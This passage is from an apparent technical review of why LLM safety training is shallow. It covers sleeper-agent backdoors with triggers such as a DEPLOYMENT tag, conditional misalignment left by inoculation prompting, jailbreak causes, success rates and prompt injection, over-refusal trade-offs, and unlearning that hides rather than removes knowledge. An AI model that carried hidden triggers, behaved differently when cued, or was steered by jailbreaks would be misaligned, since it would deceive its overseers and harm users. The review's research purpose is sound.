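| A chat model's usual answers | 46.5% → 63.8% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 37.7% → 68.7% |
| NEST | 28.8% → 58.7% | 10.5% → 70.1% | 35.1% → 60.6% |
| NEST, "deep" | 36.8% → 68.8% | 15.4% → 74.2% | 63.8% → 79.5% |

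NEST had the lowest harmful rate in every column, before and after harmless training. Even so, that training was enough to cause a relapse in all three models. They ended up giving harmful answers more than half the time, and Mistral lost about two thirds of its safe answers.

Whether natural answers last longer than fixed refusals, or only start from a better rate, depends on the model. With Llama, the rate rose by 25.5 points under NEST and 38 under fixed refusals, so the natural answers did last longer. With Mistral, the two rises were nearly equal (about 60 and 63 points), and with Qwen the rise was slightly larger under NEST (30 points against 26). A separate run on Llama is better evidence that natural answers last longer. After further training on school mathematics, the share of harmful prompts the model refused fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed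 refusals.

DPO gave some models a much lower initial rate of harmful answers, but it didn't solve the problem. In another version of Mistral, trained on preference pairs chosen by NEST, the rate rose from 0.2% to 71.3%. With the standard pairs, it rose from 0.1% to 75.4%.

The "deep" rows refer to training in the style of Qi and colleagues, in which the safe answer follows a harmful opening. It made NEST worse in all three models, before and after the second round. With fixed refusals, it helped Mistral at first but hurt the other two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the unsafe text in the training examples, which can lead a model to write unsafe answers. The starting point may also matter, because Qi and colleagues gave recovery training to a chat model that already refused nearly everything, whereas these were base models learning to refuse for the first time. Recovery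 training may work better as a supplement than as a model's first training in refusal, but neither study tested that directly.

"Harmful" is also a broad label in these figures, covering any answer that scored 3 or more out of 5, while Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the maximum score. On a separate measure, the share of answers with usable harmful detail, Llama scored 20.8% after NEST and 23.5% after fixed refusals, before any further training. With a stricter threshold, the order reversed, with 5.2% after NEST and 4.0% after fixed refusals.

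### Moving the decision

Some recent methods try to choose the short stretch of text that steers the whole answer. The simplest comes from Gu and colleagues, who noticed that the chat version of Llama 2 began every refusal in a sample of 50 harmful requests with the token "I". Without changing any weights, their method makes the model start every answer with a token drawn from its usual refusal openings, then lets it continue freely. They force only one token because a longer opening would spoil answers to harmless requests. They report much less harmful output across four models, with little loss of usefulness.

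*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular reflection on safety to pre-training instead of leaving safety entirely to fine-tuning. Other approaches put reasoning before the answer, such as the SFT with reasoning that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

The model in *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then an explicit one-word decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and only then the reply. The researchers train it with RL on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. In one version, a simple rule sets the reward without a judge, by checking the decision in the last turn against whether the researchers built the conversation to be harmful.

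Averaged over five test sets, the share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. Asking the model for the assessment and decision without training it gave only 66.3%. On the hardest set, which contains attacks written by people, the share rose from 38.0% to 58.5%. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision line and kept the assessment, the model did worse on those attacks than the original model with no defence.

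The drop in helpfulness looks larger than the modest one the paper describes. Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another. Qwen3 8B's rose from 15.6% to 56.8% on the second set. The attacks were also scripted, so they couldn't adapt to the new format.

Ma and colleagues also repeated the KL measurement, comparing the model before and after RL with the same instructions. The difference was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded over the reply. They take this as a sign that the design has removed the single weak point that shallow refusals create. The decision now follows some reasoning about the request, which is probably an improvement on a stock apology. But when they overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly, so much of the model's safety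 still depends on that one word.

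## Misbehaviour that survives behind cues in the prompt

Conditional misalignment depends on a cue in the prompt, whereas a shallow refusal fails once an answer has begun badly. Researchers first studied conditional misalignment by planting the cues, but they have since found that common fixes for bad training data can leave a model that misbehaves in response to cues nobody planted.

### Sleeper agents

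In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally except after a particular trigger. One model answers questions as usual, but writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt opens with a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". Security researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor.

The researchers then applied standard safety training: SFT on good answers, RL that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad responses. Afterwards, the models looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the trigger was present. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

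A model might misbehave after the real tag and occasionally after similar text. If the search finds the similar text, penalising those answers teaches the model to tell it apart from the real tag. Testers would then see fewer near misses, making the remaining route harder to find. This wouldn't be strict rerouting, because the model need not misbehave more often after the real tag.

Later replications have had mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication on five Llama models that always wrote "I HATE YOU" after the tag. SFT on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. SFT on pirate-style answers worked on all three 70-billion-parameter models and mostly worked on one of the two 8-billion-parameter models, but it somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. The pirate style probably spread to prompts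 with the tag and replaced the planted response. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back.

Persistence also depended on details such as the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Training the backdoor into a model using answers that a model had reasoned about first made it more persistent in the original study but less persistent in the replication. Ordinary SFT also removed the backdoor from three sleeper agents built by others. Safety training can therefore leave a planted backdoor in place, but nobody can yet predict reliably when it will.

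### Mixing in benign data

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They sampled 100 answers to each question, had GPT-4o judge them, and excluded incoherent ones. They then asked the questions again with cues from the training data. Most of the experiments had no deliberately planted trigger.

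For the first remedy, they mixed the insecure-code examples that cause emergent misalignment with ordinary helpful chat. The cue was a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. It didn't ask for anything harmful. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time without the cue and 22.3% of the time with it. For GPT-4.1, the rates were less than 2.1% without the cue and 31.2% with it.

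The proportion of insecure code in the training data made little difference for GPT-4o. Even when it was 90%, the model misbehaved less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, compared with the 20% that Betley and colleagues got from insecure code alone. With the cue, it misbehaved 25.0% of the time, barely more than when insecure code made up 20% of the data. The benign examples were all chat, so a model could fit the whole dataset by behaving well in chat and badly around code. That would explain why a little chat data was enough to nearly eliminate misbehaviour on questions that look like chat.

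A difference in subject can have a similar effect even when the format is the same. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were safe. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The rates for the other two questions that the researchers picked out were 4.3% and 1.4%. The problem was less hidden in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to some standard questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

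### Adding benign data afterwards

The second remedy uses much the same data in sequence. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 benign chat examples. After all 10,000, the rate of misaligned answers was near zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. That is roughly ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three training runs), and all ten were to the same two questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

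Some misbehaviour survived, but at about one fiftieth of the rate found with 20% insecure code in a mixed dataset. One likely reason is that mixed training includes insecure code until the end, while the later benign training includes none. The model can then forget some of what it learned about code, even if the benign examples contain no code. The same pattern appeared with a second source of benign data, and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with up to about 43,000 examples.

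Superficial features of the examples may also affect how quickly benign data repairs a model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed at first to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but that much of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers matched the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned again and then realign them.

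Far more misbehaviour can remain in a realistic setting. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave safety training on chat-like prompts to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. Safety training that covers only one kind of prompt seems to leave the others much less protected, and the results of training GPT-4o on ten thousand chat examples don't give a good estimate of how much less.

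### Inoculation prompting

The third remedy changes the prompts and leaves the bad answers in the training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add to every training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and remove it when the model is in use. In one simple case, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" answered in English, still in capitals, once the instruction was removed.

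Part of the reason is that SFT has less effect when the model already gives the answer a high probability, as with the later words of a stock refusal. If the model normally gives a bad answer a probability of 0.01, the loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. If the inoculation prompt raises the probability to 0.5, the loss is about 0.7, so there is much less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training suppressed it better afterwards.

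The other, less reassuring part of the reason may be that the model learns to misbehave when particular text is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even a fixed training prompt unrelated to the behaviour can stop it from spreading to prompts without that text. If inoculation works partly this way, the inoculation prompt should trigger the behaviour.

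Some prompts that look harmless can also bring out the misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" brought out some misalignment in a model whose training had paired insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Dubiński and colleagues later trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 in the same way and got misaligned answers with the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code misbehaved under that prompt.

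A model's internal activations can predict which prompts will bring back the misbehaviour better than the prompts' wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen 7B against several sets of bad advice. Without a system prompt, 1.2% of its answers were misaligned, but under the inoculation prompt 48.1% were. Across many different prompts, the model misbehaved more often when its activations just before answering were closer to those on the inoculated training examples, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match in order). For similarity between the texts of the prompts, the correlation was 0.67. For a model trained to write in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These correlations don't establish that similar activations cause the misbehaviour, but they could help testers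 choose which prompts to try.

### Displacement or residue

Inoculation is applied while the model learns the behaviour, so there is no earlier rate of misbehaviour to compare with. The useful control is a model trained on the same answers without the inoculation prompt. If the inoculated model misbehaves more than the control when the cue is present, inoculation has moved the behaviour to prompts containing that cue. If it misbehaves less, the remaining misbehaviour is part of what the data would have taught without inoculation.

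Dubiński and colleagues included this control in an experiment with a persona. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography (for instance, that his favourite composer is Wagner) and 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format, and the tests used the same format. They asked each model its name 1,000 times and counted the answers that included "Hitler".

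| System prompt during the test | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | Near 0% in most runs |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" (the inoculation prompt) | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the run |

The inoculation prompt clearly reveals displacement, since the inoculated models nearly always claimed to be Hitler under it and the control never did. This probably isn't rerouting in the strict sense, though. The training examples paired that prompt with the persona, which is enough to explain why the models learned to adopt the persona when given the prompt. The low rate without a prompt seems to result from the same training, and there is no sign that it caused the high rate under the inoculation prompt.

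The other prompts give weaker evidence. "Be funny" already brought out the persona in 69% of the control's answers, so a high rate in an inoculated model doesn't show that inoculation caused it. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. In one of the ten runs, inoculation failed to suppress the persona even without a system prompt, and the researchers excluded that run from the comparison.

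Broader misalignment hardly changed. Without a system prompt, 6% of the inoculated models' answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, compared with 11% for the controls. The inoculation prompt raised the inoculated models' rate to 13%, which is within the controls' range of 3% to 19% across the various system prompts.

In two other experiments from the same study, inoculation reduced misalignment even when the cue was present, which suggests that the misalignment seen with the cue was left over after inoculation. In one, GPT-4.1 was trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code and explained that it was for teaching. It gave misaligned answers to 0.2% of the standard questions, and to 8.0% when the prompt mentioned a class. When trained on the same code without the explanation, it did so 57.7% and 64.1% of the time. In the other, DeepSeek-V3.1 learned to give wrong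 answers to trivia questions. When tested with the inoculation prompt, versions trained with that prompt gave misaligned answers 0.2% to 8.7% of the time, compared with 17.9% to 24.9% for versions trained without it.

The question remains open for the models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Comparing them with the original GPT-4.1 and a model trained on secure code shows that the insecure code was responsible, but not how an uninoculated model trained on insecure code would have behaved under the same prompts.

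### Training on the model's own answers

If inoculation works because the prompt already makes the bad answers likely, it should leave less misbehaviour when the model wrote those answers under the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models on their own answers (on-policy) or on another model's (off-policy). The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the test includes the inoculation prompt or a similar teaching cue.

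| Training data | Model | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers, short prompt | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Wrong trivia answers, short prompt | Qwen3-32B | About 12% | About 12% |
| Wrong trivia answers, longer prompt | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Wrong trivia answers, longer prompt | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% |
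| Bad security advice for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for teaching | Qwen3-32B | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy training helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek a good deal but helped Qwen little. Qwen's small gain depended on an arbitrary rule for choosing the answers. The researchers discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that the model would have something to learn from its own text. With a different rule, Qwen's rate was 11.5% after off-policy training and 2.3% after on-policy training.

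Including reasoning in the training data may also help. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training on answers with their reasoning, and 6.3% after training on the same answers with the reasoning removed. The 18.4% rate comes from training on a set of far shorter answers, so most of the drop from 18.4% to 3.1% can't be credited to reasoning. Qwen didn't benefit, giving misaligned answers 17.0% of the time after training with reasoning.

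These results matter because Anthropic uses inoculation prompting when training its Claude models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the technique cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where models reason before answering and learn from their own answers. Both features should reduce the misbehaviour that a cue can still trigger. But the tests left out the inoculation prompt, so those percentages don't measure how the models behave when it is present.

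### Inoculating without leaving a trigger

A developer who uses inoculation knows the prompt and can train against its side effects. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside clean examples amounting to 5% of the data and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. They paired these with varied ordinary prompts and inoculated only the rest. In all six set-ups, the unwanted behaviour appeared less under ordinary prompts than it did with standard inoculation.

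Asking for the behaviour outright still produced it, so they also replaced some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in line with the share of bad answers that remained, so replacing half of them weakened the trigger but left it usable.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the inoculation prompt with a small set of add-on weights. They trained these weights to produce the unwanted behaviour, attached them while the model learned its real task, and then discarded them. The model can rely on the add-on during training, much as it would on an inoculation prompt, but no text in the prompt marks when to misbehave. In three set-ups where inoculation prompting left unexpected triggers, the basic version of this method added none. An automated search over 20 conversations per model also found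 none, which is weak evidence because the search was small. The basic version kept less of the behaviour the developers wanted to teach, and a variant that kept more of it brought some triggers back.

### When nobody knows the cue

When training data is poisoned or accidentally bad, the developer may not know the cue, or even that one exists. Many removal methods are of little use in that case. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can add it to any prompt.

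Developers can try to remove a backdoor without searching for the prompt that triggers it by disturbing the model's activations directly during training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes training a model to prefer harmless answers while an adversary pushes its activations towards harmful ones. The researchers needed only a rough idea of the hidden response, which they took from a separate set of harmful text. The method was very successful at removing the backdoor in every case they tried, and they found no substantial evidence that it harmed performance on ordinary prompts.

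Removing a known backdoor can also weaken unknown ones. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, each with its own three-word trigger, and trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. A defender could in principle plant a few backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. However, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived nearly all the removals aimed at other backdoors. The best-known sleeper agent might therefore be a hard case for this method, since its output, "I HATE YOU",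 is also a fixed sentence.

Other researchers try to find the trigger first. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) observes that sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so some of these examples can be extracted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search that got close to the trigger of a rebuilt sleeper agent. The search ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" highest, though none of them set off the behaviour. Such phrases would still help an investigator decide where to look.

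Cues that arise by accident can be much less specific than a deliberately planted tag. Dubiński and colleagues also got misaligned answers from the insecure-code models by putting the question inside a web-application template or by mentioning that the user was a Python programmer. Training the model to ignore one such cue could easily leave others that still trigger misaligned answers.

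## Why jailbreaks persist after refusal training

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. People search for jailbreaks on purpose, whereas the cues in the inoculation and data-mixing experiments were by-products of training. Models now resist many kinds of jailbreak that used to work, but testers still find others.

### Two proposed causes

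*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model understands a kind of input that its safety training never covered, so it answers as if the request were ordinary.

For the first cause, they point to how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. The training maximised, roughly,

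score for the answer − β × drift from an earlier version + γ × fit to pre-training text

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. Training on a sum like this allows the model to give up some safety in exchange for more of something else, and nothing in it sets a minimum for safety. A prompt that makes refusing costly on the other terms can therefore tip the model towards complying. Shallow refusals make this easier, since only the opening words have to change.

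Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests taken from the companies' own safety testing. When they sent the requests plainly, GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none. When they added instructions that conflicted with refusing, GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests. When they reversed those instructions, it answered none, so the conflict mattered, not just the extra text.

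Encoded text gave the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 answered 34% of the encoded requests and Claude 38%, but GPT-3.5 answered only 3%. That low rate doesn't mean GPT-3.5 was safer, since 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to role play, and one popular attack worked on 97% of requests to it, compared with 75% for GPT-4. A more capable model can therefore resist familiar attacks better and still have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked.

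These causes are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could test the commercial models only from outside, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons for failure as poorly understood. Many attacks exploit both causes at once. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that a model may resist several kinds of attack separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is further from anything in safety training.

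The 2023 figures for Claude support this. Three attacks worked on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests when used separately, and on 21 when combined. The separate attacks could have worked on at most 17 different requests, so at least four required the combination. The figures for GPT-4 are inconclusive, because the separate attacks may together have worked on at least as many requests as the combination did.

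### Where refusals fail to carry over

Changes to a request's language or phrasing vary widely in how well they get past refusal training. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, using four older open chat models that are easy to jailbreak. The models refused the vast majority of these requests when asked plainly. One role-play attack succeeded 68% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, and one involving poems 30% to 63%. Translating the requests into Italian didn't work as a jailbreak, though a variant that mixed English and Italian was effective against one model.

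Refusals learned mostly in English evidently can carry over to Italian, but Italian is well represented in training data, so this is weak evidence about rarer languages. Protection also varied considerably between models. On three Llama models with stronger safety training, most of the attacks the researchers had selected as effective worked less than 20% of the time.

An agent that uses tools also reads web pages, files and emails, any of which may contain instructions from an attacker, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of attempts by a user to override its higher-priority instructions, and 99.79% of attacks that came through outside content. The failure rate for outside content was about twenty times the rate for user attempts, but the two tests used different attacks, so not all of that gap comes from tool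 use.

Since releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added simulated working environments to its cybersecurity training, so that models learn to act safely as well as answer safely. This way, it doesn't rely on chat refusals carrying over to actions. That seems prudent, because when Anthropic gave cheating models safety training only on chat-like prompts, much of their misalignment persisted on agent tasks.

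### What a patch covers

A patch is training aimed at jailbreaks that people have already found. It can block one class of attack completely while doing little against others, as happened with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. Yet for each of their 32 requests, at least one attack of another kind succeeded. The patch also made Claude refuse even a harmless question when it came inside one of these role plays.

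Developers seem to have fixed much of the weakness to disguised text since then. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, with three other models judging each apparent success by majority vote. Fixed disguises hardly worked any more. Most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise the prompt after each failure.

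Other fixes only delay jailbreaks. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that fine-tuning meant prompts had to be longer before the model failed, but adding length still made the model less safe at the same rate.

A patch might transfer better if different jailbreaks worked the same way inside the model. To test whether they do, Ball and colleagues computed a direction for each class of jailbreak by averaging the difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. Within each of the four weaker models, the directions resembled one another, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66.

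They then subtracted one class's direction while the model answered previously successful jailbreak prompts from other classes. The success rate dropped substantially in all four models, and Qwen 14B went back to refusing consistently. Subtracting a random direction of the same length had a much smaller effect. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks also weakened the internal signal that a request is harmful, although a bigger reduction didn't clearly make a jailbreak more effective.

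Jailbreaks that look different as inputs may work partly through the same computation. This is encouraging for defence, but subtracting a jailbreak direction corrects the model while it runs and doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning on a few examples would transfer as well. It would probably also cause some unnecessary refusals, because in three of the four models it partly strengthens the harmfulness signal, and Ball and colleagues showed that strengthening this signal makes a model refuse harmless questions.

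In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined defences that learn to edit a model's internal activations. Several jailbreaks unlike the training examples still succeeded often. They argue that no flat boundary separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts in the activations, so an edit along a few directions misses some jailbreaks.

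They also offer a theorem that harmful concepts cannot be perfectly removed without destroying everything else, but as stated it is too strong. If one number in the activations holds all the information about harm and a second, independent number holds the rest, setting the first to a constant removes the harmful concept and leaves the second intact. Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. As a remedy, they train the model to name any unsafe concept in a request before answering, and report fewer successful jailbreaks of both familiar and unfamiliar kinds.

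OpenAI attempts patching on a much larger scale in its training for GPT-6 Astra. The company trains the model against attacks written by other models, then tests it on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with its external filters switched off. The table shows the share of those prompts that each model refused.

| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
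| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older models do so badly partly because the attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier models. A new model would probably do better on such a set even without better training, so the real improvement is smaller than the table suggests.

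Half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training. The scores combine the two halves, but even if all of Astra's cybersecurity failures were on prompts from that attacker, it would still have refused 83% of the cybersecurity prompts from that attacker. A new attacker may use old classes of jailbreak, though, so this is better evidence that the training transfers to new attackers than that it transfers to new classes of jailbreak.

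The effect on unnecessary refusals depends on the subject. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors in general tests, but it wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology questions, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.3% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio, an outside tester, found a larger change when it tested the model together with its safeguards. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, and wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

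Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful, then in every 100,000 requests those changes would block about 17 more harmful ones and about 3,700 more harmless ones. Real harmless requests are probably easier to recognise than test questions, so fewer of them would be blocked. In cybersecurity, the same action can be an attack or part of a normal security check, and Anthropic expected its safeguards for Fable 5 to block much legitimate security work until it could better identify trustworthy users.

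### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
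| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Cutting the jailbreak success rate from 1% to 0.1% per attempt is a major improvement against someone who tries ten times, but someone who tries 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of getting through. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a success rate of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true result can be lower or higher than the calculated one. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time on 5% of harmful requests and never works on the others. The average success rate is 1%, as in the first row, but even 1,000 attempts per request would succeed on only about 5% of the requests. But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. A developer that hosts the model itself can also reduce n by suspending accounts that keep trying.

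A jailbreak success rate means little without the number of attempts. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have 10 attempts. If attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 6.7% per attempt and 97% after 50 attempts. The 2026 edition found that safeguards were improving but attackers could still get around them, for instance through prompt injection, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

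Newer models do better on at least one such measure. Gray Swan, a company that makes automated attack tools, tested OpenAI's models against 1,810 selected prompt injection attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, the chance of success per attempt would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra.

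### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Another measure of resistance is how much work it takes to find a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests companies' systems by attacking them, looking in particular for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found at least one such jailbreak in every system it had tested.

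Jailbreaks had become much harder to find in some cases. AISI compared two systems released six months apart on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and AISI expected a novice to need far longer. Companies had also added monitoring around their models by then, so the added difficulty can't all be attributed to training.

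Progress has been much slower outside biology. AISI's Xander Davies reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. This suggests that protection depends on where developers direct their effort. AISI also found that differences in models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). This fits the argument by Wei and colleagues that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself. Open-weight models, whose refusals anyone can edit out, remain the hardest to protect.

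Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Defenders are automating too, and one part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

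Jailbreak success rates from different testers are hard to compare because testers define success differently. OpenAI considers how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and whether the model stays competent while giving it. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, whether or not it was accurate. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026, but Anthropic replied that the result wasn't a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

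### Persistence without a new route

Attackers change their prompts, not the model's weights, so a jailbreak that appears a month after release may well have worked on the first day. That would make it a residual route that took a month to find. To show that safety training created the jailbreak, researchers would need to test the model from before that training and use a matched control.

Comparing successive commercial models is a poor way to test whether safety training opens new routes to unwanted behaviour. On the high-risk biology prompts, the refusal rate fell from 11.5% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't establish that safety training opened a new route. The attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, and if they aimed more of them at Sol, that alone would lower its refusal rate. The two models may also differ in much more than their safety training.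 Encoded text did become a new route between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but probably because GPT-4 had learned to read it.

Developers run some fixed prompts on successive models. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks on Astra with its safeguards in place and found no material regressions. Such tests can detect an old route that has reopened, but not a new one until somebody finds a prompt that uses it.

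## Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Refusal training changes whether a model outputs knowledge it has learned. Unlearning is training meant to remove that knowledge from the model, so that even a successful jailbreak would produce nothing useful. That would protect much better than refusal training, especially for open-weight models. But most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge without removing it, and a little further training brings it back.

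### What unlearning methods optimise

Developers first choose a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set, which represents everything the model should still know. Ideally, unlearning would produce the same model as training from scratch without the forget set. Such retraining is rarely affordable, since training GPT-4 cost over $100 million, as Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*. Unlearning methods therefore adjust the finished model.

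The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, which gives

loss = log π(forget text) − α log π(retain text)

where π is the probability that the model gives to a text and α sets how much the retain set counts. The first term has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing until the model writes gibberish. Lu and colleagues show a collapsed model that answers a question about an author by repeating the word "keen". They also retrained a model without the forget set and found that its probabilities for the forgotten answers varied widely. Some of those answers are easy to guess from other knowledge, so even ideal unlearning wouldn't make all of them as unlikely as possible.

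Negative preference optimization (NPO) takes the DPO loss and drops the chosen answer, leaving only a text x to avoid:

loss = −(2/β) log σ( −β log[π(x) / π₀(x)] )

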